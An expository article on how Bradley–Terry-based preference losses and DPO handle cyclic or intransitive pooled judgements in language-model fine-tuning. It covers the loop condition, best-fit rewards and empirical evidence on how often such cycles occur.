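# Pairwise preference losses and cyclic judgements: what they can represent and which ranking they recover

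## What does the pairwise logistic loss assume about annotators?

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of web pages and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers show annotators, who may be people or other models, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response annotators prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists preference fine-tuning as one of three methods that developers now combine after the initial training, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

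A developer trains a model on annotators' choices by minimizing a loss, a formula for how badly the model fits the data. According to Lambert, most preference tuning uses a loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, the reward, and treats the gap between two rewards as the strength of the preference between those responses. This puts all the responses in a single ranking, which is a substantial assumption because a population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member has a consistent ranking.

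### From comparisons to a trained model

The classic case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose training methods ChatGPT largely inherited. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. A ranking has no loops, so the pairs from any one ranking agreed with each other, and inconsistency could enter the data only when the researchers combined different rankings. Other early projects asked for graded answers, for example on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that they still reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training.

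The next step is to fit a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer of a language model and trained what remained to output one number for a prompt and a response. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward of response y. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

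Here P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the win probability of y₁ over y₂, meaning the share of the population that prefers y₁, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log-odds of the win probability, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. If the rewards are equal, the population splits evenly. If they differ by 1, 73% prefer the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, 88% do. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

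Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In chess terms, it assumes that each player has one strength and that upsets are luck. These strengths determine the odds as well as the order of the players. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

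The pairwise logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under this model. For a dataset D of prompts x, each with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it is

L(r) = −E₍ₓ, y_w, y_l₎∼D [ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ],

where E stands for the average over the dataset. A recorded choice costs 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner is 2 ahead and 2.13 when it is 2 behind. If every annotator chose the same response, the loss would keep pushing the rewards apart without limit. Annotators who chose the other response pull them back together. Suppose 55% choose A over B. The two pressures then balance where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.55, a gap of about 0.20. Any single pair on which annotators divide has a balance point like this, though whether one set of rewards can reach all the balance points at once depends on how the win probabilities fit together.

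In the final step, the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards. The usual objective is to find the policy π, meaning the model's probability distribution over responses, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x)).

The average is now over prompts and the responses that π generates. π_ref is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the rewards are unreliable.

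### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the objective above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

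r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the remainder into the pairwise logistic loss produces the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E₍ₓ, y_w, y_l₎∼D [ log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ].

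DPO's implicit reward is β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if training has made the response y more likely and negative if it has made y less likely.

DPO drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop but keeps the same assumption about annotators. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as fitting a Bradley–Terry model in different variables. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the implicit reward can express any reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt that has no effect on choices. So even with a fully flexible model, DPO cannot fit judgements that the ordinary reward model cannot fit.

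A small gap in reward can have a large effect after policy training. The 55% majority for A over B gives a reward gap of 0.20. If β is 0.1, the probability of A relative to B at the optimum is e², or about 7.4, times its value in the reference model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that policy training can magnify errors that looked minor when the developer fitted the reward.

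### Majority cycles and where they come from

Leaving exact ties aside, a majority prefers response A to response B when the win probability of A over B is above one half. Together, these majority preferences form the majority relation. The relation is transitive if, whenever a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. If the relation is not transitive, it contains a majority cycle, a loop of responses in which a majority prefers each one to the next and the last one to the first. Rewards cannot represent such a cycle because they are ordinary numbers. If r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(C) cannot be above r(A).

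A single annotator can produce a loop. Someone who guesses at random on the three pairs among A, B and C will do so one time in four, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are loops. Model annotators produce loops too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports them in the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in all four settings it examined, and generally more of them when the systems being compared were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was even less consistent. The paper suggests that it could not tell the responses apart, so its biases determined its choices.

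Loops in an annotator's judgements do not by themselves contradict the Bradley–Terry model. The model treats each choice as partly random, so some loops appear by chance. Hamilton and colleagues point out that, under the model, any loop of three is exactly as likely as its reverse. Over many repeated choices these chance effects average out, and the win probabilities still follow one ranking. But an annotator with a systematic bias may produce loops that persist however often the choices are repeated.

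Cycles can also arise when nobody makes a mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described how in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard version of his example, known as Condorcet's paradox. A population is divided into three equal groups. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority of 2/3 prefers A to B (the first and third groups), 2/3 prefer B to C (the first and second), and 2/3 prefer C to A (the second and third). The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

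### An example population

Condorcet's groups are symmetrical, so no even-handed method could rank any one of the three options above the others. A lopsided population better shows which response a method favours, so the one below is the running example. Its members fall into four groups, and each column shows which groups hold the preference named at the top.

| Share of population | Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A |
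|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 40% | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| 15% | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| 5% | B, A, C | no | yes | no |
| **Win probability** | | **0.55** | **0.85** | **0.55** |

Adding the shares in each column gives win probabilities of 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for A over B, 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.85 for B over C, and 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for C over A. All three are above one half, so the majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states that, for three responses, the majorities form a cycle exactly when these three probabilities are all above one half or all below it.

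Whichever response a model gives, most of this population would prefer a particular other one. If it gives A, 55% prefer C. If it gives B, 55% prefer A, and if it gives C, 85% prefer B. The mismatch with the Bradley–Terry model is large. Given that 55% prefer A to B and 85% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 87% prefer A to C, but only 45% do.

### Noise or real disagreement

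How a developer should interpret a population like this depends on why people disagree. One possibility is that there is a single correct reward and annotators report it with errors. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model pipeline described above, makes this assumption. It is reasonable when annotators are judging which of two answers gets the arithmetic right. More annotators then give a better estimate, and a majority cycle is a sign of a problem with the labels or with the model of the errors.

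Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. In that case nobody is mistaken, and treating the minority's answers as noise misdescribes them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on the pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

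The loss cannot distinguish annotators' errors from differences in taste, because it uses only the pooled choices. The agreement rates that developers usually publish don't distinguish them either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about 73% of the time. That figure would arise if every comparison had one right answer and each annotator independently found it 84% of the time. It would also arise if nobody erred and every pair of responses split the annotators 84 to 16 by taste. Asking the same people the same questions again would help to separate the two explanations, since careless errors should vary between occasions more than settled tastes do. But a standard reward model is trained without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context", a term that covers both an individual's lapses and differences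 between people.

If the disagreement is real, a better estimate of the win probabilities will not remove the cycle in the example population, because the cycle accurately describes what those people want. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining their rankings into one, and that choice can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which the majority preferences form a cycle. Applied to this case, three well-known voting methods produce three different rankings, each with a different option first.

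## Which pooled judgements can a single reward represent?

A reward can represent a population's judgements by a weaker or a stricter standard. By the weaker standard, the reward must score the majority's choice higher in every pair. By the stricter one, the gaps between rewards must also give the right win probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula. The weaker standard is enough if the goal is only to rank responses. The stricter standard matters too because the pairwise logistic loss depends on the win probabilities, and policy training depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their signs.

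### Matching every majority

Liu and colleagues use the weaker standard, which a reward meets if r(y) is above r(y′) whenever more than half of the population prefers y to y′. This standard doesn't specify how a reward gap relates to a win probability. If no reward can meet it for a given population, then no method that gives each response one score can match that population's majority preferences, whether or not the method uses Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair ties exactly, a reward that meets the standard exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

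If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can agree with all of them, because each response in the cycle would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, we can build a reward from the top down. We start at any response and keep moving to another that a majority prefers to the current one. We can never return to an earlier response, since that would complete a cycle, so with finitely many responses we must stop at one that beats all the others. We give that response the highest reward, set it aside and repeat the process among the rest. The resulting order agrees with every majority, and any numbers that follow the order will work as rewards.

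Any cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to detect cycles. Liu and colleagues show this by supposing that the shortest cycle has four or more members, with A and B first and Z last, so that a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers Z to A. If a majority prefers Z to B, dropping A leaves a shorter cycle. If a majority prefers B to Z, then A, B and Z form a cycle of three. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest. Nine responses to a prompt require checking 84 triples.

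The shortcut fails when there are ties. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. No three of these responses form a cycle, yet no reward can match the four majorities. Ties are unlikely in a large population, but they are common when an even number of annotators judge each pair.

### Matching every win probability

The stricter standard requires the log-odds of every win probability to equal a difference of two rewards. Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

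[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore also add up to zero. If this total, called the loop sum, is nonzero for any loop, no reward reproduces the win probabilities.

The converse also holds, as long as no win probability is exactly 0 or 1. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) gives a short proof. Pick one response R as a reference, set its reward r(R) to zero, and let the reward of every other response be its log-odds against R. These rewards fit every comparison with R. For any two other responses Y and Z, the loop through R, Y and Z sums to zero, so the log-odds of Y over Z must equal r(Y) − r(Z). It is therefore enough to check the triples that contain R, because if they all sum to zero, every longer loop does too.

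This condition is much stricter than the absence of cycles, which only restricts which win probabilities can exceed one half. Nine responses have 36 pairwise win probabilities, but their rewards have only eight free values, because adding a constant to all nine rewards changes none of these probabilities. The other 28 win probabilities must therefore take the values determined by the first eight.

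The condition has several names. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along a chain of comparisons. One motive is that if one player finds K an easier opponent than L, every other player should too. The same equation appears in Andrei Kolmogorov's work on random processes that look the same run forwards and backwards. Other writers call it an arbitrage-free condition. In currency trading, this means that a trader who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars should end up with the original sum.

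A population can fail the test even when its majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. The win probability is 0.6 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C, so the majorities are transitive and match the order A, B, C. But odds of 1.5 to 1 at each step multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model requires a probability of 0.692 for A over C. The model treats the move from C to A as two separate improvements, which together should win over more people than either one alone. The probability stays at 0.6 because the same 60% form the majority in every comparison.

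A dataset may not contain the loops needed to detect a violation of the loop condition. Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that any set of comparisons without a loop fits some Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a dataset has only two responses for each prompt, an unrestricted reward can fit it perfectly whatever the population prefers, so a good fit is no evidence that the loop condition holds. When all pairs are available, checking a small random sample of triples can be enough. By their argument, if the win probabilities would have to change by at least 0.05 on average to fit any Bradley–Terry model, checking 22 random triples finds a violation with probability at least two thirds, however many responses there are. But their test assumes exact win probabilities, and a developer has only estimates from a limited number of annotators.

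### Pooling groups with different rewards

Pooled preferences generally do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, even when every group in the population does. Suppose the members of the two opposed camps are now a little unpredictable. In the larger camp, people prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 9 to 1 each, and so A to C at 81 to 1. In the smaller camp, all the odds are reversed. Each camp follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Pooled together, they prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.58 each, and A to C with probability 0.598. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities would imply 0.656 for the third.

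Pooling can even create a cycle. If three equal groups rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and each group prefers each item to the next in its ranking with odds of 9 to 1, then the pooled probability is 0.604 that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A.

Pooling averages probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model adds log-odds, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. The average of the groups' rewards is itself a valid reward. For the two camps, it puts A ahead of B by 0.44 and ahead of C by 0.88, but the pooled choices have log-odds of 0.32 and 0.40 for the same comparisons. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), the average reward is the best target for a single policy that has to serve several types of user, but learning it takes additional information about the annotators.

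Georgakopoulos and Tyros suggest classifying populations by the smallest number of Bradley–Terry models whose equally weighted average reproduces the win probabilities. If that number is one, the population follows a single Bradley–Terry model. If it is a larger number d, it is as if each pair of players picked one of d games at random and played it, with each player's strength depending on the game. They leave open whether a quick random check like the one for a single model exists for larger numbers.

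### What training finds instead

Developers work with records of winners and losers, so it helps to restate the condition in those terms. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from P(x, y, y′), the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. They show that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the data if and only if there is a positive function h such that

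P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The reward is then log h(x, y). This is the loop condition again, since ratios of this form multiply to one around any loop.

Pukdee and colleagues also note that the condition always holds when a developer draws the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The ratio then factors as required, and the reward is log[p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)]. Synthetic datasets fit this description when one generator writes the "good" responses and a separate one writes the "bad" responses. Making each winner by editing a loser breaks the independence, so they warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit such data.

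Independence is a sufficient condition, though, not a necessary one. They prove that any Bradley–Terry win probabilities could have come from some pair of independent draws, but a real dataset with those probabilities may have come about differently. The guarantee also has little to do with people's preferences. When the data come from two generators, the reward measures how much more likely the first is than the second to write a given response. These data can fit the model perfectly even if people's judgements of the same responses are cyclic.

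When the condition fails, training still returns a reward, and Pukdee and colleagues prove which one. Take all the records for one pair, and let p be the win probability of the first response and q the model's prediction for it. The average loss on these records is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice, the loss that remains even when the prediction is perfect. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a two-way choice,

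KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the average divergence. With enough data and a flexible enough reward, the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the population in this sense, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it comes before annotators.

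For the two camps with fixed rankings, if every pair is equally common, the closest model predicts 0.567 for A over B and for B over C, which understates both majorities, and 0.633 for A over C, which overstates that one. The misfit raises the loss by only about 0.002 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), and the model still ranks the options A, B, C. Pooled judgements can therefore fail the stricter standard with almost no harm to the fit or the ranking.

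More data does not remove the error caused by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to judgements that do not follow one. Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of synthetic win probabilities, one that follows a Bradley–Terry model and one that does not, and chose them so that the same Bradley–Terry model was closest to both. They then trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, and the learned rewards approached the same target for both sets. With more comparisons, the average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the other data, where part of the error would remain however many comparisons they added.

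Minimizing the logistic loss can produce the wrong ranking even when some reward would give the right one. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) give an example in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, using the Elo rating from chess, which is a Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. The best of three players narrowly beats both of the others, while the second-best beats the weakest by a wide margin. For instance, let A beat B and C with probability 0.55 each, and let B beat C with probability 0.95. There is no cycle, so Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some reward puts A first. Yet if every pair is equally common, the reward that minimizes the logistic loss puts B above A.

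### The symmetric cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates the loop condition with Condorcet's population of three equal groups, which has a 2/3 majority at each step of the loop. Each win probability has log-odds of log 2, so the loop sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. A single reward could represent these judgements only if the sum were zero.

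To find the best fit, suppose every pair is equally common and write the three reward gaps around the loop as d₁, d₂ and d₃. The loss on a pair with gap d is

f(d) = −(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d).

This function is convex (its graph curves upwards), so the average of f over three gaps is never below f at the average gap. The gaps around a loop always average zero, so the loss is at least f(0) = log 2, or 0.693 nats. It reaches that value only when all three gaps are zero.

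So the best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. A model free to predict 2/3 each time would have a loss of 0.637 nats, which is 0.0566 nats lower. This difference is the divergence of an even split from a 2/3 majority. A population evenly split on all three pairs would produce the same rewards, so the rewards alone can't show whether people were indifferent or held strong views that formed a cycle. The loss could distinguish the two cases only if the developer also knew the lowest loss possible.

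Dong and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this excess loss. For a single loop of three equally common pairs, the bound is κC²/18, where C is the loop sum and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. It holds if the model's predictions are no more extreme than the win probabilities. For the symmetric cycle the bound is 0.053, close to the actual excess loss. For a given κ, doubling the loop sum quadruples the bound. The lopsided example population, with win probabilities of 0.55, 0.85 and 0.55, has a loop sum of about 2.14, slightly larger than that of the symmetric cycle.

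If every annotator has a consistent ranking, the win probabilities in a symmetric cycle of three can be at most 2/3 each. This is because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the loop, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Stronger cycles require longer loops or inconsistent annotators. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* treats the extreme case.

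In that 2026 paper, every recorded comparison goes the same way round the loop, so the outcomes are perfectly predictable. If no pair has more than c times as many comparisons as any other, the average divergence from every Bradley–Terry model is at least (log 2)/c. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison.

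A developer may see no sign during training that the judgements are cyclic. Georgakopoulos and Tyros point out that the usual algorithm for fitting the model converges even on a loop in which each player beats the next 90% of the time.

### DPO and larger networks

DPO's implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, but it is still one number per response. The gaps between rewards therefore sum to zero around a loop, and Dong and colleagues extend their lower bound to the DPO loss. On the symmetric cycle, the best fit makes the three implicit rewards equal, so training must multiply the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor. If these are the only possible responses, their probabilities must add up to one, so the factor is one and DPO returns its reference policy unchanged.

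Training a separate reward model leads to the same result. When all the rewards are equal, changing the policy cannot increase the expected reward, so the Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the policy at the reference and the annotators' judgements have no effect. If the reference model gave A 80% of the time, the trained model would too, even though two thirds of the population prefer C to A.

A larger network does not help as long as it outputs one score per response, because the three gaps between r(A), r(B) and r(C) add up to zero however the scores are computed. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts, one from features that fail to tell responses apart and one that remains because no scores fit the pooled judgements. Better features can eliminate only the first part. To represent the cycle, a model can't just score each response separately. It could, for example, read both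 responses together and predict the win probability directly.

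## How often are pooled judgements cyclic?

People with consistent rankings can together produce any pattern of majorities, as David McGarvey proved in 1953. To make a majority prefer A to B, he added two people to the population. One ranks A first, B second and the remaining responses after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining responses in the opposite order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, and they cancel each other out on every other pair, so this method can set each majority separately.

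For n responses, the recipe needs n(n − 1) people. It produces the loop A over B, B over C and C over A with six people, two holding each of Condorcet's three rankings. For nine responses it needs 72 people, and every majority is 37 to 35. So cycles are always possible, and how often they occur depends on which rankings people hold.

### Random rankings

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportion of a population holding each ranking, with every division equally likely, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a majority cycle (the exact probability is 1/16). Real populations may be much less varied. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a cycle if everyone judges the responses along the same scale, such as length, and prefers those nearer to a personal ideal.

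For larger sets of responses, Liu and colleagues study a panel of m annotators, where m is at least three. Each annotator independently draws a ranking of n responses from the same distribution. They prove that the probability of a cycle somewhere in the panel's majorities is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of a cycle therefore approaches one exponentially as responses are added.

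They prove this under each of two assumptions about the rankings. The first is that all n! rankings are equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. The second is the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds however many responses there are, and c₁ and c₂ then depend on those bounds and on the panel size.

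Adding responses can make a cycle much more likely. Suppose three annotators each rank three responses uniformly at random. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18. Nine responses can be split into three triples with no response in common. Such triples are independent of each other, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 16%. With 99 responses there are 33 separate triples, and the chance is at least about 85%.

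A cycle among some responses need not affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them. But they show that, under the same assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority, also falls to zero as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators it falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

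### When the panel grows instead

These theorems concern the majorities of a panel, which can differ from those of the population it came from. Under impartial culture, every win probability in the population is exactly one half. For the Luce model, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent description in which each response i has a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ, and the annotator ranks the responses in order of arrival. The probability that i arrives before j is

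λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ) = σ(log λᵢ − log λⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λᵢ, so under both assumptions a single reward represents the population exactly, and the population has no majority cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel's majority differs from the population's on some pairs.

If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators has a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle. With 101 annotators the chance is below 0.2%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. Equal weights are the exception. The chance then rises from 5.6% with three annotators to about 8.8% with a very large panel, because there is no true majority preference between any two responses.

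The theorems of Liu and colleagues show that if a panel's size is fixed and the number of responses keeps growing, the panel's majorities will almost certainly contain a cycle. This is narrower than their conclusion that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. The cycles are real when the panel is itself the group that the model has to serve, such as a committee. But when the panel is a sample from a larger population, the Bradley–Terry reward may be right about the population even though the panel is cyclic. If the population contains groups with different Luce weights, pooling them can create a true majority cycle, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

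### Noise that looks like a cycle

Preference data are often thinner than a panel's complete rankings, with a different annotator labelling each pair once. Suppose the win probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A are p, q and s. If the three labels are independent, they form a loop with probability

pqs + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − s).

If all three labels are coin flips, this is one quarter. The table compares that case with three other populations.

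| Population | A over B | B over C | C over A | True majority cycle | Chance that single labels form a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce weights 4, 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 | no | 18% |
| Evenly split on every pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no | 25% |
| The lopsided example population | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 | yes | 29% |
| Condorcet's three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes | 33% |

A population with a clear ranking produces loops more than half as often as Condorcet's population does, so a raw count of loops means little without a baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models' preferences among films, uses two baselines, coin flips and simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same data. Both use the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data.

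Collecting more labels for each pair and taking the majority helps if the population has a real majority on each pair. With enough labels, cycles disappear for the population with a clear ranking and always appear for the two cyclic populations. For the evenly split population, they keep appearing by chance however many labels are collected, because the majority of an odd number of coin flips is itself a coin flip. Near-ties also produce chance cycles until the number of labels is very large. Dong and colleagues therefore require each of the three majorities in a cycle to exceed one half by a set amount.

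Establishing a weak majority takes many labels. With 100 labels, the standard error of an observed share is about five percentage points, so an observed 55% could easily come from an even split. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 270 labels to find a 55% share significantly above one half. Two of the three majorities in the lopsided example are that small.

### What a statistical test can establish

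Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a non-significant result may mean that preferences are transitive or that there is too little data to detect a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the hypotheses, so that a significant result is evidence for transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A is preferred to B at least half the time, and B is preferred to C at least half the time, then A is preferred to C at least half the time. Apart from the treatment of exact ties, this is the same as having no majority cycle.

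Suppose 60% of the labels favour A over B, 60% favour B over C and 60% favour A over C. The nearest population that violates the condition is one in which A and C tie. With n labels per pair, the test statistic is

2n · KL(0.6 ‖ 0.5),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence scaled by the amount of data. A researcher can reject the hypothesis of a violation at the 5% level if the statistic is above 4.23. With 100 labels per pair it is 4.03, which is not enough even though all three majorities fit one ranking. With 110 labels it is 4.43. If the majorities were 55% instead, it would take more than 420 labels per pair.

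With more than three responses, the test uses the triple that comes closest to a violation. Toyoda proves that the threshold of 4.23 still works in large samples for any number of responses. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, the false positive rate stayed close to 5% even in the least favourable case. But the test requires the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, which preference datasets seldom provide. Toyoda leaves unequal and missing comparisons to future work.

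### Loops in one person's choices

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports the best-known experiment on loops within a single person's choices. Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, whose odds were nearly the same, but the better odds between the two extremes, which would produce a loop. He screened 18 students, kept the eight whose choices leaned this way, and then had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern. Because Tversky selected them for it, the experiment shows that such loops can occur, but not how common they are.

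Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which re-examined Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that a person may have a consistent ranking on every occasion, but that the ranking may change between occasions. Someone who uses Condorcet's three rankings equally often will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the three probabilities around a loop must add up to between 1 and 2, whether the choices come from one person or a population of consistent annotators. The paper found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with such mixtures of rankings.

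This weakens the evidence that individuals are irrational, but a single reward still cannot represent win probabilities of 2/3 around a loop, whether they come from one inconsistent person, one person whose preferences change, or three groups that disagree.

### Elections and surveys

Elections provide the longest record of pooled rankings. Adrian van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, covered 265 elections from 37 studies, and 25 of them (9.4%) had a cycle. That rate may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann avoided that problem by using every three-candidate contest they could extract from a collection of 84 ranked-ballot elections. Of these 883 contests, 0.7% were cyclic.

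Cycles do occur in large electorates. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in 2001 from a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

The rate of 0.7% is far below the 6% for random mixtures of rankings, probably in part because voters often place candidates on a common political scale. Responses from a language model can differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, and annotators may weigh these qualities differently. Election results are therefore a weak guide to how often judgements of responses are cyclic.

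### Predicting the outcomes of games

Another way to look for intransitivity is to check whether a model that allows it makes better predictions. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, compared such a model with Bradley–Terry on match results from professional players of the strategy video game StarCraft II and from men's professional tennis. They held back 30% of the matches in each dataset for testing.

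| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Share of player pairs who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, Lee and Chen's model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

Allowing intransitivity in Lee and Chen's model raised its predictive accuracy by more than five percentage points for StarCraft II and lowered it slightly for tennis. They suggest that the results differ because StarCraft players choose among combat units that counter one another, whereas professional tennis players quickly exploit any one-sided opponent.

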